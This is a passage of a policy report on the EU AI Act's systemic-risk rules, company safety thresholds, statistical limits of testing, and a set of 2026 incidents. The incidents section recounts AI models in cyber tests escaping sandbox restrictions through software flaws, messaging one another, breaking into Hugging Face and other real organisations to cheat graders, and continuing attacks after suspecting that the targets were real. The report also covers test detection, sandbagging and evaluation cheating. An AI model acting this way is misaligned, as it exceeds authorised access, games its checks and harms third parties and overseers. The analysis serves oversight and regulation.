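Next the company analyses these risks by testing the model, reviewing records of past incidents, and tracing the steps that would lead from an ability to harm. Its testers must be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the likely attackers, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days or more is appropriate for most of these tests. Outside experts must test the model too, unless it is no more dangerous than one the company has already shown to be safe, or the company has searched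 for qualified testers and found none.

The company then has to estimate the probability and severity of each harm. It can use percentages and sums in euros, or just words like "unlikely" and "high".

The company then compares the results with its tiers. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and describe abilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something or users may get around its safeguards. It decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must set their criteria in advance, so they can't relax them when a launch is near. They can still rewrite the framework, but they must record what they changed and why.

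If the risk is too high, the company may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the whole assessment. A tier is therefore not a ban, and even the "unacceptable" tier in a template framework by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers risk that would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Once the company concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable, it sends the AI Office a report that explains its reasoning and what would make the conclusion wrong.

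Most of this is ordinary risk management. The requirement to estimate probability and severity especially weakens Ebers's claim that the systemic-risk rules do not depend on the probability of harm. But the tiers measure hazard, because they describe what a model can do, and a company's model can reach a tier before anyone has estimated how likely an attack is. The drafters also included proportionality and the precautionary principle in the recitals, and they ask companies, on precautionary grounds, to consider where the technology is heading as well as what it can do now.

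### Four compulsory risks, and one that is not

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Weapons.** The model could make it much easier to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or make such an attack much worse.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on power or water systems.
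- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions.

The list doesn't include discrimination or any other risk to fundamental rights as such. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, notes that companies must consider fundamental rights when they compile their own list of risks. But a company can consider discrimination and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it, whereas it can't reach that conclusion about weapons.

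This was one of the main disputes during the drafting. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. A draft in March 2025 made it optional, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that a voluntary code was narrowing the law. Civil society groups objected too. The final text is a compromise that requires providers to consider these risks but lets them decide whether to treat them as systemic.

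The drafters had a legal argument, since Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a simple CV-screening tool can discriminate without those capabilities. Critics could answer that the same article explicitly mentions fundamental rights, and that a bias does more harm the more people use the model.

The drafters gave priority to severe and sudden harms even when these were hard to measure. A company can test for discrimination by changing the name on a CV and comparing the model's answers, which is far easier than testing for loss of control, so the difficulty of measuring harm doesn't explain the choice. Carey had worried that companies would instead concentrate on whatever engineers could measure.

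A company that leaves discrimination out of the risks it identifies must describe in its report to the AI Office how it identified them. The public may see only a summary, so the people affected can't easily check the reasoning.

### Who signed

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still meet the duties in Article 55.

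In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, the drafters say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers. They were among those who wanted the Commission to raise the compute threshold, or at least give companies a quick way to contest it. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff so that it would have enough people to read the reports.

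### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks of this kind before the Code existed, and the Code lets them keep their own definitions. These are some of the main thresholds, with the date of each version.

| | Weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (February 2026) | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | No formal threshold |
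| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High": it helps novices create known threats. "Critical": it helps experts create dangerous new ones | "High": it removes obstacles to attacks on a large scale. "Critical": it can attack well-defended targets without human help |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | It helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

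Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to ordinary risk assessment because it refers to expected harm, but the company still needs a way to estimate expected harm from a test score. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law sets its thresholds at 50 people and $1 billion, so an accident could be a catastrophe under that law and fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

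The frameworks also differ in what happens at a threshold. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches "High", and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". Anthropic used to promise to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that stopping by itself would achieve little if less careful competitors carried on. That may well be true, but Anthropic's safety standard now depends partly on what other companies do.

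Companies sometimes act cautiously without a formal threshold requiring it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities, although the company's framework didn't require this. The decision was sensible, but nobody could have predicted it from the framework, which is supposed to make such decisions predictable.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

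OpenAI's cyber threshold got its first serious test in August 2026, when the company announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had done so well in preliminary tests that it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

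"Cannot rule out" is a precautionary standard. OpenAI acted before it knew that Astra had crossed the threshold, and delayed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It tested its safeguards harder and, OpenAI later said, strengthened its protections against cyber abuse. Around the same time it paused some training for two weeks, but the reason it gave was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, not the rating.

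*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, compares the model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite". Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are an imperfect guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

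On 1 December, Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) published stronger evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The institute built Zero Energy to be much harder, with stronger security and no way in left on purpose.

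Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network with a security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
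| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's view that both models were "Critical".

The test had important limits. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack, though many are less secure than Zero Energy.

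The model got into a hardened network without help, by a route nobody planned, so it came close to meeting the half of OpenAI's definition about carrying out a new attack from a general goal. The evidence for the other half is weaker. A test on one simulated network isn't enough to show that the model could break into "many" real critical systems, and Irregular's "Elite" results suggest that some targets were still beyond GPT-6 Astra. Since either half is enough, the rating looks justified.

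The consequences of a "Critical" rating are less clear. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required the company to halt further development at "Critical" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a "Critical" rating. The rating allows work to go ahead with strong enough protection, unlike the top band in the Health and Safety Executive's scheme, where an activity should normally stop.

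The rating doesn't specify how strong that protection has to be; OpenAI decides that. It also doesn't include an estimate of how many criminals would try to misuse the model, how many would get past the safeguards, or how much damage they would do, and it doesn't account for the model's benefits. The ability that makes a model dangerous to a hospital's network also helps the people who protect that network. In August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions because, as Axios reported, the ordinary models kept refusing their requests.

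### What tests can and can't show

It is much easier to prove that a model can do something than that it can't. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. If its true success rate were p, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be p^12, which falls below 5% when p is below about 78%. So the model very probably succeeds in more than three-quarters of such runs, at least on this network.

Now suppose a company wants to show that its model almost never does something disastrous. If the true rate of failure is p and the company sees no failures in n independent trials, it can be 95% confident that

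p < 3 / n (approximately)

With 1,000 clean trials it can claim only a rate below 1 in 333. To get below 1 in a million it would need about 3 million trials, and the standard for aircraft, one in a billion per flight-hour, would take 3 billion hours of testing. That is more than 340,000 years. (Aircraft engineers get around this by calculating from the failure rates of individual parts. Nobody can yet take a language model apart like that.)

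Even these figures are reliable only if the trials resemble real use, and the model may be able to tell that they don't. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting a test and deliberately doing worse on it. A company has to minimise this risk when it tests, but that is difficult if the model notices things its testers didn't intend to reveal. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent it had run in a closed test environment worked out which organisation was running it, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed some of the institute's research activities, despite the institute's precautions.

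A model that hides an ability would look safer than it is, and one that cheats can look more capable. In July the institute found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It also found that giving a model more computing power during a test changes its measured ability and how difficult a task it can do. A model could therefore be below a threshold when its developer stops testing after $100 of computation and above it when an attacker spends $1,000.

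Capability tiers are still useful despite these problems. If a model passes a test for a dangerous capability, that is good evidence of danger, provided the testers have ruled out cheating. But the problems make a failed test only weak evidence of safety, which is why the Code has a safety margin. Each company decides how wide to make that margin.

What a model can do is also only a partial measure of its risk, particularly for biological weapons, which involve practical obstacles that a model doesn't remove. Cyberattacks have fewer physical steps, and testers can simulate most of an attack from beginning to end. Capability tiers are therefore probably more informative for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. They are probably least informative for loss of control, where the danger depends on what a model is inclined to do as well as on what it can do. The Code allows companies to include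 such inclinations in their tiers but doesn't require them to.

### One model at a time

A company compares one model with its tiers and decides whether the risk from that model is acceptable. Nobody has to add up the results. Suppose 50 models each carry a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, and their developers all consider that acceptable. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

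1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

or about 1 in 20. Few people would accept that figure if somebody asked them about it directly, but under the Code no one is responsible for asking.

The risks may not be independent either, because models can share weaknesses, like the one in Mehta's example, and can affect each other. The Code lists collusion, conflict and other interactions between AI models among the possible sources of risk, so a company should think about them. But a company can test only the models it has access to, and it knows little about what its competitors' agents will do when they interact with its own. Northern Rock's supervisors had a similar problem when they assessed one bank at a time.

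Openly available models cause a different problem. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the cyber abilities of two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven months, people will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027. OpenAI's safeguards won't apply to that model, and its users will be able to remove any it comes with.

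One provision of the Code reflects this. A developer doesn't have to protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This makes sense for each company, since a thief would gain little, but it means the least careful developer can lower the standard for the others.

### Low marks for the frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria they had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

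Companies scored worst on the parts that matter most for tiers. None reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. Most companies scored close to zero on searching for dangers that weren't already on their lists. Their plans for loss of control mainly described research they hoped to do.

The frameworks also left companies a lot of discretion. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who made the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Several companies compared their models' risk with that of competitors' models, which could lower everyone's standards over time. If each new model were allowed to be 5% riskier than the last, the risk would double after about 14 releases.

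These marks are harsher than they look, because aviation and nuclear power, the fields used for comparison, had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They graded what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do, and the scoring involved some judgment. The frameworks, including Anthropic's, have also changed since then.

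Besides the comparison with nuclear plants, they compared AI companies with one another. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices scored 75% and the median was 20%. Some governance measures, such as appointing a risk officer, don't require a scientific breakthrough. In risk analysis and evaluation, even the combined best practices scored only 39%, so the whole industry was weak there.

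Vague promises in companies' frameworks matter more now that laws refer to those frameworks. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but a promise that the company "may consider" something is hard to break. A company with a precise framework therefore takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework, when it should take on less. The Code partly corrects this by requiring measurable tiers from the companies that signed it.

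### Should someone set a number?

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed risk thresholds as a remedy in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold directly sets how much risk is too much, which a capability threshold does not. For example, it might require that a model not raise the yearly probability of a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

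An example with invented figures shows what this adds. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Experts estimate that 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, and that the model without safeguards would raise each group's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The added risk is about

20 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.0018

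This is 18 times the limit, so the developer could release the model only if its safeguards stopped at least 94% of misuse attempts. A capability tier would have required only "strong" safeguards without specifying a percentage, which is roughly what OpenAI's "Critical" rating does.

The weakness is that nobody knows how many such groups there are. If there are 200 instead of 20, the safeguards have to stop 99.4% of attempts. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same objection to probabilities of extinction, and it applies to any disaster without a track record.

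Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept that risk estimates are unreliable, so they recommend that companies use a risk threshold to set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions about models. A wrong estimate would still put a capability threshold in the wrong place, but the assumptions would be written down, so someone who thinks there are 200 groups could show what would change. They also think that regulators are ultimately better placed than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear, a decision the EU's Code leaves to companies.

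The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) came to a similar view after an expert meeting on risk tiers. It favours numerical tiers because they show what harm to expect and how much a given safeguard helps, not merely that a dangerous ability exists. Where numerical tiers don't work, it recommends systematic qualitative modelling.

*Bounding the Black Box*, by Natan Levy and Gadi Perl, is more ambitious. It proposes that a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies. A statistical test would then show whether a system meets that limit, without access to its inner workings. For an image recogniser, the test makes many small random changes to a picture and records the system's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. It fits a bell curve to those scores and calculates how often the confidence would be high enough to cause a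 mistake. If the average score is 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a mistake requires 0.50, then a mistake is four standard deviations above the average and has a chance of about 1 in 32,000.

The bell curve lets engineers estimate how likely a rare failure is without waiting to see one. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 artificial neurons, the estimates were within 1% of the exact answers and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. But the method relies on the curve being accurate where there are no data, which is also where Weitzman's fat tails are a problem. Levy and Perl check whether the scores fit a bell curve, and acknowledge that they don't always.

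To cover more than one picture, the method averages the results for many inputs and bounds the error with a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality. With n independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the average is off by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). For 95% confidence, n must be about 1.84/t². An error of one percentage point therefore requires roughly 18,000 inputs, which is quite practical, but an error of one in a million requires 1.8 trillion.

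The method suits the high-risk systems that the AI Act sorts by use, such as a car's braking system, which Levy and Perl use as their case study, and perhaps a CV tool. It deliberately leaves out malicious attacks, so it can't certify a frontier model against most of the dangers in the Code. An attacker doesn't choose requests at random. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes of format made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 50 would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

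## 2026: models escape from tests and the law is tried

Developers test a model before release to find out how dangerous it is and which safeguards it needs. They often switch off protections that the public version has, so that they can measure the model's full abilities. In 2026, several models being tested this way got into the computer systems of real organisations, so the tests themselves became a source of risk.

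### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The most serious incident began with a test of hacking skills inside OpenAI. Many copies of a model each had to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden answer, in an environment without open access to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the copies got past these restrictions through previously unknown software flaws. They also found a way to leave each other messages, although they were supposed to work alone. In July some of them broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

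The models attacked another company to try to cheat, though nobody had told them to attack it. They tried to cheat mostly because some tasks looked impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved, but these made up 93% of the tasks the copies discussed with each other. Many copies already had the right answer and carried on only because they wrongly believed the grading software would check how they had found it. Some noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. Several refused to take part, but at least one went ahead after another copy told it to.

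OpenAI had warnings. One of its teams saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI also has software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company later estimated that the software's current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

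A research prototype model did most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release this model and has since deactivated it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, played a smaller part.

### Anthropic and Google find their own cases

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, across six of those runs, Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, the outside security company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra, supplied environments for the tests. Anthropic had told Claude that everything was a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

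The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company's systems and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation and put harmful code in a public software library, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic took this as a cautiously hopeful sign about newer models, though it admitted that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

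At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intends). By September it had disclosed a fourth case and changed its view. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

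Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during tests by Irregular. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that the fictional target shared its name with a real company. The model stopped once it identified the systems as real. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) adds that Google reported no damage and did not consider this misalignment.

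In August OpenAI (2026) also disclosed two further incidents, both in tests that outside organisations had run.

| Company that built the model | Who ran the test | Internet access | What happened | Date disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Restricted, but the models got round this | Models entered Hugging Face's systems | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, with Irregular | Open by mistake | Models entered three organisations' systems | 30 July |
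| OpenAI | Irregular | Open by mistake | A model entered a real website | 4 August |
| OpenAI and another company | Britain's AI Security Institute | Open on purpose | Models went beyond the agreed limits 19 times, twice in OpenAI's case | 4 August |
| Google | Irregular | Open by mistake | A model entered three companies' systems | 18 September |

Better preparation could have prevented most of these incidents. Someone needed to check that the network connection was closed and that the fictional company didn't share its name with a real one. The Hugging Face incident is more worrying because the models defeated restrictions that OpenAI had tested.

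The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly set up, drew both lessons in September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel says the immediate lesson of the Hugging Face incident is that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It is more worried that agents may pick up their own goals from the way companies now train them, and may then deliberately disobey safety instructions and hide what they have done. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat uncertainty as evidence that people will keep control.

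### A hazard without a use

The AI Act's high-risk tier couldn't have covered OpenAI's prototype, because the tier classifies systems by their use. The prototype was already dangerous, but it had no customers and no listed use, and OpenAI had no plan to sell it.

The Act's systemic-risk tier fits the danger much better, because it depends mainly on what a model can do. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models that haven't reached the market, so this tier might not have covered the prototype either. The problem is when the duties start. Under the EU's Seveso rules, by contrast, a chemical plant's operator has duties before the plant opens.

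Another problem with tiers based on capabilities is that somebody has to test a model to find its tier, and the test may be more dangerous than the product. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding computer systems during the same kind of test. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A law that starts to apply at release would cover only the safer setting.

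Safeguards for testing must therefore depend on something the developer knows beforehand, such as how much computation it used or what its last model could do. OpenAI has since adopted an internal capability tier of this kind. It monitors the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model can use software tools in a test or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

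### The AI Office starts work

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. Companies now have to answer its requests for information and give it access to their models where necessary. The Office can also ask a company to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million.

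The duties themselves had applied to companies since August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them for the first year. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the companies that Claude and Gemini entered all happened during that year.

Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that by 21 September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information. It asked how companies secure their models, monitor them after release and let outsiders test them. The Commission had also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an earlier incident in May, when its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

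On 9 October the AI Act's Scientific Panel, which is separate from the UN panel, held a special meeting. Its 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission lists the meeting's subjects as loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The same day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

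The experts seem to have been less comfortable. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says they told Virkkunen that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported. Their concern may be consistent with Virkkunen's view, since companies can fail to follow good rules.

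Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Scientific Panel met again on 23 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission hasn't found that either company broke the Act.

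Even a successful investigation might not change much if the AI Office relies on its power to restrict products. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut down one model and switched to another. OpenAI had already deactivated its prototype, which was never on the market, so there was no product to withdraw. Pandit suggested that regulators spell out which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem. Such a requirement would be more useful here than a recall.

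### Does the Act cover a test?

Three provisions protect research, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) sets out:

- Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. This exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions.
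- Article 3(63) keeps models in research, development or prototyping out of the definition of a general-purpose model until they reach the market.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks these provisions settle the matter. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In his view, its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and it would be a stretch to say an agent goes into service by escaping.

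The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously help the Commission. It seems to cover planned trials, such as a hospital testing a new diagnostic tool on its patients, whereas OpenAI believed its models were in a closed environment.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious than Scannell. He told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. He agrees that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market. He also points to the EU's law on product liability, which lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control without its consent. He asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it didn't want a model to escape, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent it.

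The Commission says that companies must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". It held this position before the 2026 incidents. *Generally Speaking* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, described the Commission's view in similar terms.

But a Commission official, speaking anonymously, told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." According to the official, the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The official considered the Hugging Face incident such a case, and Euronews noted that it had affected customers in the EU.

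These two statements fit together fairly well for a model that a company eventually sells. The company has duties during training, and once the model is on the market, the AI Office can review how the company met them. The statements fit much less well for a prototype that will never be on the market, because no later event brings its training and testing under the Act.

The Commission may be able to avoid this problem by relying on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already released Sol, so it already had to assess the model's systemic risks, including those from development. If the Commission can show that OpenAI failed to do this, it doesn't have to prove that the Act covers the prototype. But a future incident may not involve a released model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that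 later ones may not be. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also notes that the reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach.

### Models that never leave the company

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover a model even if its developer never releases it. She starts from OpenAI's finding that an internal-only model had the broadest role in the incident. She writes that the question matters especially for recursive self-improvement, because companies that use AI to build better AI often use it internally.

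The Commission's guidelines are one basis for this conclusion. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the guidelines treat a company as placing a model on the market if it uses the model internally in a process that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for a chatbot it sells in Europe. The model might be essential to that service, so the company might have to assess the model's systemic risks even though no customer can use it. If the company only runs experiments on the model and then deletes it, the argument for requiring an assessment is much weaker. OpenAI's prototype looks closer to the second case.

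In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) finds four ways to read the Act as covering internal deployment and tests them against the research exemptions. The exemption for scientific research is particularly complicated because much of what an AI company does could count as scientific research, but a company that studies a model to build its next product isn't doing so solely for science.

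Article 2(1)(a) creates another difficulty because it treats AI systems and general-purpose models differently. It covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and a provider can put a system into service by using it itself. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. A company's own use of a model therefore brings the model under the Act only if that use counts as placing it on the market, as the guidelines say it sometimes does, or if the model is part of a system that the Act covers.

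On the text alone, Scannell has the better argument about a pure research prototype, and Andrš has the better one about a model that already supports a company's products. A court may eventually have to decide how to tell the two kinds of model apart.

The official's position would be an awkward rule even if it were legally sound. Two companies could run equally careless tests, and only the one whose model harmed somebody in the EU would face enforcement. If 2% of careless tests led to such an escape, the AI Office would have no case against the other 98%. Euronews reported that the Commission compares an escaped model to a virus that escapes from a laboratory. But governments require laboratories to contain their viruses before any escape, so the comparison supports rules that apply during testing. California's SB 53 does this in a limited way by requiring large developers to explain how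 they manage the risks of internal use.

Other laws don't depend on a model's status. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the break-in at Hugging Face violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

### The high-risk rules wait

While the AI Office was preparing to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, lawmakers postponed the rules on high-risk systems. They adopted the amending regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the AI Office got its new powers.

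| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

One reason was the delay to the technical standards. Another concern was whether national authorities would be ready. In September 2025 Virkkunen still opposed a delay but stressed that both the standards and the authorities had to be in place (MLex, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission was still calling on governments to appoint authorities properly and give them enough resources (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).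 The amendment was also part of a wider effort to simplify EU law, and governments discussed it in a group devoted to simplification (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2026).

The EU therefore began enforcing its rules for the most advanced models before the high-risk rules it had designed first. Neither set of rules had a formal standard, but companies could follow the Code of Practice for the rules on models, so the order doesn't show that lawmakers cared more about catastrophe than about discrimination. Still, the high-risk rules don't protect someone rejected by a biased CV tool in 2026, and critics who think that attention to catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms can cite this result.

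It is also the opposite of what one might expect from Ebers's demand for evidence, because the EU started with dangers that are much harder to measure than bias in a hiring tool.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it employs more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in late July. Both figures are well below the 100 safety staff the Code's drafters wanted.

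Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found all three incidents by the day after it started looking. If 40 officials spent ten minutes on each run, they would need about 15 weeks of full-time reading. The AI Office therefore has to rely on companies' own searches or get similar tools and access itself.

### Slowing down

The incidents led some AI companies to call for slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a "pause" was needed for safety research to catch up. Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, warned that the company wasn't on track to reduce the risk of a "catastrophic" loss of control to an acceptable level.

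Governments and campaigners made proposals of their own in September:

- Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said she would bring the leading companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. A Commission spokesperson nevertheless said that the EU already had what it needed to enforce security safeguards.
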